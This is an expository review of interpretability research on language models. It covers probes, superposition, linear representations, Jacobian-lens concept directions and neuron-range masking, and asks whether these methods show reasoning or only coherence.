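# Locating concepts in language model activations, and whether probes show reasoning or coherence

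## What it means to encode a concept, and how reasoning differs from coherence

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. In doing so, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to find out what they represent. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the activations alone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue of what activations contain. Early studies looked for grammatical categories, the roles words play in a sentence, and sentence length.

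Later work has turned to larger properties, such as whether an argument is valid. Suppose a probe separates good arguments from bad ones with 90% accuracy. That accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model computed what follows from what or only detected that the good arguments read more smoothly. The two are hard to distinguish because good arguments in ordinary writing also tend to be coherent and to have true conclusions.

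### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are" because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". A lookup table then turns each token into a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ runs into the thousands for a large model. This list is the start of the token's residual stream, and every layer of the network reads from it and adds to it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the residual stream before layer $\ell$, the layer does two things in turn:

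$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

(Both formulas leave out a rescaling step.) Components add to the stream without overwriting it, so its value at any layer is the original token list plus the sum of all earlier components' outputs. Researchers can therefore ask what each component contributed.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head computes three shorter lists of numbers from each token's residual stream, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at the current token with the keys at that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. It then multiplies this sum by another matrix and adds the result to the current token's stream. At "cabinet", a head that gives a high weight to the word "keys" can copy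 over the information that the subject is plural. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward block, works on each token separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Here $W_1$ expands the stream into a longer list, $\sigma$ acts on each entry by itself (in the original design it sets negative entries to zero), and $W_2$ brings the result back to length $d$.

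After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at "cabinet" into one score per vocabulary token, and the scores into probabilities. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the matrices to reduce the error. To write a longer text, the model appends a chosen token and runs again.

Sentences like this one are a standard test. Millière describes a 2016 experiment in which Linzen and colleagues gave them to a recurrent language model, an older design. With four misleading nouns between the subject and the verb, the model did much worse than chance. BERT, a small transformer, later handled the same task almost perfectly. So something in BERT's activations must track the number of the subject, and single neurons are the natural place to look for it.

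### Neurons and superposition

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations, but papers differ on which activations they mean. An MLP neuron is one entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$, while a residual-stream neuron is one of the $d$ entries of $h$. Because $\sigma$ acts on each MLP neuron separately, each has its own place in the computation. No operation does this in the residual stream, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same output. This gives us less reason to expect a single residual-stream coordinate to mean anything.

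Even in the MLP block, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing each feature as a direction and letting the directions overlap a little.

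Two neurons and three features are enough to see how this works. Place the features at 120 degrees to one another:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The first neuron now reacts to all three features, while $f_2$ and $f_3$ are each spread over both neurons. We can read a feature back by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction and setting negative results to zero. If only $f_1$ is present, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, so the readout is exactly right. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both present, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the readout recovers each at half its strength. Adding the third feature causes this interference, but it seldom occurs when features are rare. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 2% of the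 inputs that contain $f_1$ also contain another feature.

It is less certain how far real models rely on superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that neurons in the first MLP layer of transformer language models are often extremely polysemantic (they have several unrelated meanings), as the theory would predict. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites experiments in which early layers held many features in superposition, while middle layers had some neurons dedicated to a single high-level feature. But Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, citing a result by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition, though it is still good evidence against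 reading a concept off one neuron.

### Decodable, used, computed with

Suppose a probe trained on the residual stream at "cabinet" predicts, on new sentences, whether the subject is plural. The subject's number is then decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. Decodability is a statistical dependence between the activations and the label, and the probe may rely on something other than the concept the label names. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which might score well by identifying individual words and mapping each one to its category.

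A second claim is that the model uses the information. If the researcher changes only the encoded number, from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely than "are". Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* includes both claims in its criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must bear information about the property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. Harding adds that the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Her example is a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation only makes sense if an internal state can represent a word as a verb when it isn't one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) agrees with the criterion about information and largely with the one about use,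 but it leaves misrepresentation out of the criteria and objects to tying representation to one task at a time.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish between information that is present, information that is usable, and information that is used. Information may be present in a format that nothing downstream could read. For example, the retina's output contains the identity of the object in view, but only long further processing makes it available. Researchers often take a linear probe's success as a sign that the format is usable, because they assume later layers can easily read off directions. Even then, the system may not use the information.

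Several experiments suggest that this happens. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials where a model had picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer's residual stream still recovered the right value with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. That accuracy would be hard to reach if the right value had been lost. It is harder to say whether the value was in a form the model normally reads, because a probe learns its own weights from labelled examples. If the model's mistakes follow a pattern, a probe could even infer the right value from the wrong one.

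Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, copying in object-token activations from another run flipped the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count there. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens, but the same copying no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related gap in a language model, where the internal features that best match a true/false probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

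Showing that a model uses an internal state doesn't establish what that state represents. Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog's optic tectum, a brain region that responds to moving dark spots and triggers the strike at prey. Biologists have known its role for decades but still debate what its activity represents. The same problem arises with language models. A model might judge arguments by counting how many words the conclusion shares with the premises, and answer "valid" when the overlap is high. A probe could decode the overlap, and intervening on it would change the answer. If valid arguments in the test set happened to share more words, the model would also score well without working out whether any conclusion followed from its premises.

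That calls for a third claim, that the model computes with the information as a reasoner would. For example, a reasoner given "Ann is older than Ben. Ben is older than Cal. Is Ann older than Cal?" combines the two relations to get the answer. Swapping the first two sentences should not change that answer. Editing the model's activations to reverse the second relation, so that they encode Cal as older than Ben, should change the answer from "yes" to "can't tell". A model that relies on the order of the names answers the original question correctly but fails these tests. Evidence for this claim has to show how the internal states relate to each other as well as what effect each one has, so it is much harder to get than a probe score.

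### Fluency, plausibility, coherence and validity

Well-reasoned text usually has other good properties too, and any of them can be mistaken for reasoning in a badly controlled experiment. Fluent text is grammatical and naturally worded. Plausible text agrees with what is true or expected in the world. Text is coherent when its sentences share a topic, refer to the same people and things, and connect in a way a reader can follow. Validity applies only to arguments. An argument, whatever its subject, is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false.

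The linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but nonsensical. Gulordava and colleagues (2018), whose study Millière describes, built similar test sentences by replacing every content word with a random one of the same grammatical form. Recurrent language models still chose the right verb form with high accuracy, only slightly below their score on normal sentences, so they did not need plausible content to handle grammatical agreement.

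The other three properties come apart just as easily:

| Argument | Coherent | Conclusion plausible | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spaniels are dogs. All dogs are mammals. So all spaniels are mammals. | yes | yes | yes |
| All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. So penguins can fly. | yes | no | yes |
| All dogs are mammals. All spaniels are mammals. So all spaniels are dogs. | yes | yes | no |
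| All dogs are mammals. All cats are mammals. So all cats are dogs. | yes | no | no |
| Spaniels are dogs. The kettle has boiled. So spaniels are dogs. | no | yes | yes |

The penguin argument is valid because its conclusion would have to be true if both premises were, but its first premise is false. The spaniel argument has a true conclusion, but its form does not support that conclusion, as we can see from the cat argument, which has the same form. The kettle argument is trivially valid because its conclusion repeats a premise, but its middle sentence is irrelevant. Coherence is a matter of degree, so the coherence column is rougher than the validity column. The first four rows are the useful ones for an experiment because they cover every combination of plausible or implausible with valid or invalid. A measure that tracks validity must group the penguin argument with the first argument,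 and the spaniel argument with the cat argument.

### A working definition of reasoning

From here on, reasoning means reaching an answer through intermediate results that depend on the problem's structure and that affect the answer. Both conditions are needed because a model might write out or compute steps that don't affect its answer, or base its answer on steps that track word overlap rather than the problem's structure.

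Many definitions of reasoning consider only the model's output. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) writes $T, A = M(x, C)$, where the model $M$ takes a prompt $x$ and a context $C$ and produces written thoughts $T$ and an answer $A$. This describes a format, which a model could follow even if the thoughts played no part in the answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) considers a functional definition, under which a model reasons if it breaks down a problem, applies logical rules and reaches the correct conclusion, even if the process is unlike human thought. This comes closer to describing reasoning, but success on a test doesn't show that the model applied any rules.

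Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that the word does not fit these models at all. A language model, on his account, is a Markov kernel, a function from a bounded context to a probability distribution over next tokens. Training rewards it for matching the statistics of text and does not enforce logic. What looks like reasoning is then a regularity that holds approximately, and Højer proposes to measure how approximately. Rewording a problem in a way that preserves its logic should shift the output distribution by no more than some small $\epsilon$, and where $y$ follows from $x$ by a given rule, the model should give $y$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$. (The second condition can only hold where the question singles out one conclusion, since the probabilities of different conclusions have to share a total of one.)

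The measures are useful, but the kernel argument does not settle whether models reason, because describing a model as a function from contexts to next tokens leaves open how it computes its outputs. A program that checked proofs flawlessly and wrote out its verdicts would fit the same description. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) observes that models often follow "smoke" with "fire" because the words occur together in their training text, which explains that case but does not show that every case is like it. On the other side, *Language and Thought* (2025) holds that models such as GPT-4 have substantial success at reasoning across many domains, and that even choosing which memorised text to repeat is a hard inference problem. This argument is based on performance, so it also provides little evidence about how models produce their answers.

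The working definition has drawbacks. It doesn't cover consciousness or understanding, and under it a pocket calculator that carries digits is reasoning about sums. It excludes good judgements made in one step, such as recognising a familiar fallacy at sight, which many people would call reasoning. The answer doesn't have to be right, since a system can combine its intermediate results correctly but start from a false one. These intermediate results may be activations, written steps, or both.

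### Three statistics

Studies of internal measures often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Cross-validation splits the data into several parts, trains the classifier on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been tested. This helps prevent a probe from scoring well by memorising examples, provided that near-copies of the same argument do not appear in both the training and test data.

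Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, but groups with a $d$ of 0.8 still overlap a lot. If both groups are bell-shaped with equal spread, a $d$ of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71.

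## Probes and concept directions

Building a probe for a concept such as "the subject is plural" starts with labelled texts. A researcher might collect 2,000 sentences, half with plural subjects, and vary their length, topic and wording so that the two halves differ in little besides the label. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

### Training a probe

The residual stream has a vector at each token and layer, so researchers have to choose which ones to probe. Since attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, a probe on the first word of "The keys to the cabinet" has no access to the subject, and a probe for whether an argument is valid has to read a token at or after the end of the conclusion. Many studies use the last token of the text or an average over all tokens. The choice of layer also matters, because the earliest layers hold little more than the current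 word and the last ones mostly hold the prediction of the next. Researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer and compare them.

They then run the model on all the sentences and save the chosen activations. Sentence $i$ now has a list $h_i$ of $d$ numbers and a label $y_i$, which is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies the activations by a list of weights $w$, adds an offset $b$, and converts the result into a probability:

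$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}.$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The sum is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probabilities. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. Without it, the probe would overfit, because activations have many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,600 training sentences, a linear classifier can almost always fit even random training labels perfectly.

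The researcher therefore keeps some sentences out of training. In this example, they could use 200 to choose $\lambda$ and the layer, and the last 200 to measure accuracy once those choices are final. Picking the best of 80 layers on the test sentences would inflate the score, since some layer would do well by luck. Even with a properly held-out score, the researcher needs further controls before concluding much about the concept.

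### The difference in means

A simpler method needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of all texts with the concept, averages those of all texts without it, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}.$$

People often call either $v$ or the probe's weights $w$ "the concept direction", but the two can point in quite different directions in activation space. Suppose the activations of each class form a bell-shaped cloud, and both clouds have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction and how those variations are correlated. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}v$. If the clouds are equally wide in every direction, $w$ and $v$ point the same way. If the texts also vary a lot in some other respect, and the direction of that variation overlaps with $v$, the classifier's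 weights tilt away from that direction.

Regularisation also affects the comparison. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and their direction approaches $v$. Two studies can therefore report different concept directions from the same activations just because they regularised differently.

### Reading a concept and writing it

A residual stream with two dimensions is enough to show the difference. Let $f_1$ be the strength of one feature, such as a plural subject, and $f_2$ the strength of another, such as a mention of furniture. The model stores them as

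$$h = f_1\,(1,\,0) + f_2\,(0.6,\,0.8).$$

The model writes $f_1$ along $(1, 0)$, but projecting on $(1, 0)$ gives $f_1 + 0.6f_2$. A singular sentence with $f_2 = 2$ therefore scores 1.2, while a plural sentence that doesn't mention furniture scores only 1. Taking the dot product with $(1, -0.75)$ instead gives $f_1$ alone, because the dot product of $(1, -0.75)$ with the second feature's direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$, is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$.

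If the two features vary independently, the difference in means recovers $(1, 0)$, the writing direction. A lightly regularised logistic regression comes close to $(1, -0.75)$, the reading direction, if the activations contain little other noise. More noise moves the best reading direction back towards $(1, 0)$. For example, if the noise in each coordinate has the same variance as $f_2$, $\Sigma^{-1}v$ gives roughly $(1, -0.29)$.

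Using the probe's direction to change a feature, or the feature's own direction to read it, causes errors. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the activation raises $f_1$ by 1 and leaves $f_2$ unchanged. Adding the probe's direction $(1, -0.75)$ raises $f_1$ by about 1.56 and lowers $f_2$ by about 0.94, so steering with it also suppresses the furniture feature. If plural sentences in the data mention furniture more often, so that $f_2$ averages 1 among them and 0 among the others, the difference in means is $(1.6, 0.8)$, which mixes the two features.

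*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls the writing direction a feature's representation vector and the reading direction its probe vector. For a clean readout, a feature's probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but the representation vectors don't have to be perpendicular to each other. In one of the paper's constructions, all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction and the features remain readable. This doesn't happen if all the vectors have lengths close to 1. Without that restriction on length, a small angle between two representation vectors does not by itself show that the model confuses the two concepts.

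### The linear representation hypothesis

The two-dimensional example assumed that an activation is a sum of features, each multiplied by its strength. The linear representation hypothesis holds that language models store features this way in general. For $m$ features with strengths $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and representation vectors $a_1, \dots, a_m$, it says that

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,a_i.$$

The idea goes back to word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent single words, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Garg and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Alain and Bengio, who found that linear classifiers could extract features such as the presence of a cat more easily from deeper layers of image models. Linear probes have since worked for many properties of text, and researchers have changed the behaviour of language models by adding vectors to their activations.

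Researchers trained a small transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece did poorly, which suggested that the representation was non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then got good results from linear probes by relabelling the pieces as the current player's or the opponent's. The first probes had failed because whether a piece is black depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of those two facts gives the answer.

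This evidence mostly concerns one concept at a time. A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can recover the concept on the tested texts, but not that the whole activation is a sum of features. Researchers also use mainly linear tools, so they are more likely to find what those tools can detect. Adding a vector and getting the expected change is better evidence that features combine by addition, but only for the features and strengths tested.

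Some features need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, Chris Olah argues that such cases don't refute the linear representation hypothesis, because the claim that matters is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, not that each feature is a single direction. A circle of days can satisfy that claim if the model adds it to other features and scales it as a whole.

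A probe for a single day would still work on such a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced around it, a probe pointing at Tuesday scores 1 on Tuesday and about 0.62 on Monday and Wednesday, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Tuesday. The probe's accuracy would not show that the days form a circle, or that Sunday is next to Monday.

Other results count against the linear claim. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that some encoded a token's position in the size of its contribution to the hidden state, rather than in the direction. Scaling that contribution would change which position it represents, not how strongly the position is represented. These networks are very different from large language models, but they show that training doesn't always produce linear features.

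### Why a linear code may not have a linear readout

The hypothesis is about how models encode features. Linear accessibility is a separate property, which requires that each feature can be recovered from a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers have often treated the two as the same, but Garg and colleagues proved that linear accessibility is a much more demanding condition.

The three features at 120 degrees from the discussion of superposition show why. Suppose the strengths are never negative and at most two features are present at once. Every point in the plane lies between two of the three directions, so we can see which two features are present and solve for their strengths exactly. But no weighted sum can recover these strengths exactly. To read the first feature's strength, a probe vector $b$ would need a dot product of 1 with $f_1$ and 0 with both $f_2$ and $f_3$. Since $f_2$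 and $f_3$ span the whole plane, the only vector perpendicular to both is zero, and its dot product with $f_1$ is also zero.

Garg and colleagues asked how quickly this problem grows. They considered $m$ possible features with at most $k$ present in any text, and asked how many neurons $d$ a layer needs. With any decoding method allowed, classical results show that about $k \log(m/k)$ neurons are enough. If every readout has to be a weighted sum with error below a fixed $\epsilon$, their theorems show that

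$$d \;\geq\; c_\epsilon\,\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

is necessary, where $c_\epsilon$ is a constant that depends on $\epsilon$, and that a number of neurons proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough. With a million features and 20 present at once, the formulas give about 200 neurons for unrestricted decoding and between 1,400 and 5,500 for linear decoding. The theorems leave the constants open, so only the gap between these figures means much.

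The proof is about interference. If the $i$-th probe vector is $b_i$, its readout is

$$\hat{z}_i = \sum_{j} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j),$$

so every other feature $j$ in the text adds an error of $z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$. Up to $k$ of these errors can add up, so it is enough to keep each one below $\epsilon/k$. Random directions achieve this once $d$ reaches roughly $(k/\epsilon)^2 \log m$, because dot products between random unit vectors shrink as the dimension grows.

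The proof of the lower bound uses the $m \times m$ table of all the dot products $b_i \cdot a_j$. The vectors have only $d$ dimensions, so the table has rank at most $d$, meaning that at most $d$ of its rows are linearly independent. Alon (2003) proved that a table with ones on its diagonal and small entries everywhere else must have high rank. If $d$ is too small, then, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\epsilon/k$. Turán's theorem, a result from graph theory, then implies that at least one probe has $2k$ different features that interfere with it by more than $\epsilon/k$. At least $k$ of them interfere with the same sign, so a text that contains those $k$ features at full strength shifts the probe's readout by more than $\epsilon$, even though the probed feature is absent.

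The bound also holds for features that are only present or absent, and for probes that add an offset and an activation function, as a standard neuron does. It assumes that every feature must be readable in every allowed combination. A researcher's probe only needs to work for one concept on ordinary texts, which is much easier. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that probes will fail, and Garg and colleagues made no measurements on language models. But it does mean that when a linear probe fails, the model may still represent the concept linearly. The upper bound is encouraging for the hypothesis because the number of linearly readable features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

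### Directions from the model's own vocabulary

Probes and mean differences both require someone to choose a concept and label texts for it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) instead looks for directions through their effect on the words a model produces. Its method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives each vocabulary token one direction per layer. The experiments used Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

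Suppose we change the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ very slightly. The change spreads through the later layers and alters the final residual stream at that token and the ones after it. For a small enough change the effect is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

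$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, gives one direction per token. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the direction in which to change the activation so that, on average across many contexts, the model becomes more likely to produce that token now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to a single prompt.

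The researchers read an activation by ranking all tokens by their scores. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. An earlier method, the logit lens, applies $W_U$ directly to the middle layers and works less well early in the network. Another, the tuned lens, fits a linear map that predicts the model's output, and it tended to show the answer and skip the unspoken steps. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, suggests that this is because a fitted map picks up whatever usually goes along with a concept, including things that later layers have yet to compute, while a derivative isolates the effect of a small change.

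Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding together a few J-lens directions with positive weights. They usually allow up to 25 directions. The closest match in this set never explained more than 10% of an activation's variance, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

In their main test, they replaced one concept with another by measuring how much of each concept's J-lens direction an activation contained, swapping the two amounts, and letting the model continue. The measurement corrects for overlap between the directions. For the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the earlier example, it would read $f_1$ with the vector $(1, -0.75)$. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the swap made the answer that matched the new concept the model's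 top choice in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

On Sonnet 4.5, swapping intermediate concepts such as "spider" took effect earlier than swapping answers such as "8", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This supports a real intermediate step, because both swaps should take effect at the same depth if the "spider" direction just contained some of the direction for "8". The result was less clear in a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, where the review reports that both swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

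Another experiment compared the J-space with ordinary concept directions. For each intermediate concept, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then split the vector into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space content at its original value. So most of a difference-in-means vector can be nearly irrelevant to the computation that researchers want to explain.

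A model's output can depend on a particular encoding of a concept in one task but not in another, even when the concept is decodable in both. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed its choice of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish.

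Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. In the heaviest version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to near zero, while judgements of grammatical acceptability and sentiment hardly changed. This is some evidence that a model can process language fluently without the activations that carry its intermediate results. Anthropic's summary says that the model lost its higher-order cognitive functions, which is too strong, because scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that includes maths and logic, held up. Translation and summarisation got worse, so the effects didn't divide neatly between reasoning and language.

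The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" makes it available to many brain processes. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, discuss the comparison and suggest that the count of 25 active concepts is too high, because several tokens often describe one idea. The evidence about intermediate steps doesn't depend on that theory, but it may depend on the model. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have a comparable J-space.

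The lens also has limits that matter for studying reasoning. It can only identify concepts that fit in a single token, and it outputs a list of words that doesn't show how they relate. "Ann is older than Ben" and "Ben is older than Ann" could both produce a list with "Ann", "Ben" and "older" at the top, although they support opposite conclusions.

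## Concept neurons, neuron groups and sparse features

A concept direction has an entry for every coordinate of a layer, so it doesn't identify which parts of the model carry the concept. To identify those parts, researchers have used single neurons, ranges of a neuron's activation, groups of neurons that fire together, and features from a learned dictionary. Ranking single neurons or finding activation ranges requires labelled texts, as training a probe does. Researchers build groups and dictionaries from unlabelled text, then work out what each group or feature represents.

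### Ranking single neurons

The simplest way to find concept neurons is to score every neuron for the concept, using saved activations from labelled texts, and sort the neurons by score. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) compares three common scores: the neuron's average absolute activation on texts with the concept, the size of its weight in a linear probe, and the difference between its average activations on texts with different concepts.

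These scores can disagree about the same neuron. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the first neuron's activation was $f_1 + 0.6f_2$ and the second's was $0.8f_2$, where $f_1$ stood for a plural subject and $f_2$ for a mention of furniture. If the two features are independent, the second neuron carries no information about whether the subject is plural, and its difference in means is zero. A lightly regularised probe still gives it a large weight, because it helps to cancel the furniture signal in the first neuron. Its average activation on plural sentences is also high if most of them mention furniture, even if singular sentences mention it just as often.

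Haider and colleagues tested the scores by masking (setting to zero) the top 30% of neurons for one emotion and measuring how well the model still recognised that emotion and the others. Their neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. In a GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task, masking the neurons with the highest average activation lowered accuracy by 74 percentage points on the target emotion and 10 on the others. Masking those with the largest probe weights lowered it by only 5 and 2 points. The probe may rely on neurons that the model doesn't use, or it may pick a few of the many that carry the same information, so that the model can still use the rest after masking. In Llama 3.2 3B, which learned the task only from a few examples in its prompt, masking affected the other emotions much more. Accuracy fell by about 80 points on the target and 51 on the others when neurons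 were chosen by average activation, and by 75 on both when they were chosen by the difference in means.

The lists for different concepts also overlap. In GPT-2, the top 30% of neurons for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones shared more than 60% of their neurons, compared with the 30% expected from random lists. Haider and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons are polysemantic. The overlap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because average activation is measured for each concept separately, so a neuron that is strongly active on all text will appear on every list.

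Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) developed sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* to measure how many neurons a probe needs to decode a concept. The researcher trains a probe on only $k$ neurons and repeats this for different values of $k$. If a probe on one neuron does nearly as well as a probe on the whole layer, the concept is decodable from that neuron. If accuracy keeps rising up to several hundred neurons, the information is spread across many neurons.

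Trying every set of neurons is infeasible, since a layer with 4,096 neurons has about $10^{16}$ sets of five. A common shortcut is to take the $k$ neurons with the largest difference in means and train a logistic regression on those. This method scores each neuron separately, so the top five may all carry the same information, and it misses neurons that help only by cancelling interference.

When the dataset is small, a neuron can also appear to detect a concept by chance. Suppose the layer contains only independent noise, and the researcher has 20 texts with the concept and 20 without. The best of the 4,096 neurons will still differ between the groups by about 1.2 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.8. Testing on held-out texts reveals this error, but not whether the neuron also responds to something missing from the whole dataset. For example, a neuron that fires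 for both city names and dates will look like a neuron for places if none of the texts contain dates.

### Ranges of a neuron's activation

A polysemantic neuron might still represent different concepts at different levels of activation. Haider and colleagues look for these levels by collecting a neuron's activations on all training texts with concept $c$, computing their average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and assigning the concept the range

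$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma].$$

The output is one activation range for each neuron and concept. The activations for each concept were roughly bell-shaped, so the range should cover about 98.8% of them. In Llama, articles near the centre of one neuron's range for science and technology news were about chips and processors. Articles near the upper end also covered business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and those near the lower end touched on sport and world news.

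To remove a concept, the researchers set a neuron to zero only when its activation falls inside the concept's range. They compared this with masking the same neurons completely, using half of the neurons in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama. The datasets covered four news topics (AG News), several emotions, and fourteen kinds of encyclopaedia article (DBpedia). The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points:

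| Model | Dataset | Target, whole neuron | Target, range only | Other concepts, whole neuron | Other concepts, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | AG News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2 | DBpedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama | AG News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama | Emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
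| Llama | DBpedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

In BERT, neither method harmed the other concepts' accuracy. Range masking also damaged Llama's general ability to predict text less than whole-neuron masking did. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts worse, rose from 7.0 to about 8 with range masking and to about 12 with whole-neuron masking.

The two methods were bound to have similar effects on the target, because the range covers almost all of the target's activations. The farther another concept's activations lie from the target's, the fewer of them fall inside that range. If the two concepts have bell curves of equal width with averages two standard deviations apart, 69% of the other concept's activations fall inside the target's range. If the averages are one standard deviation apart, 93% do.

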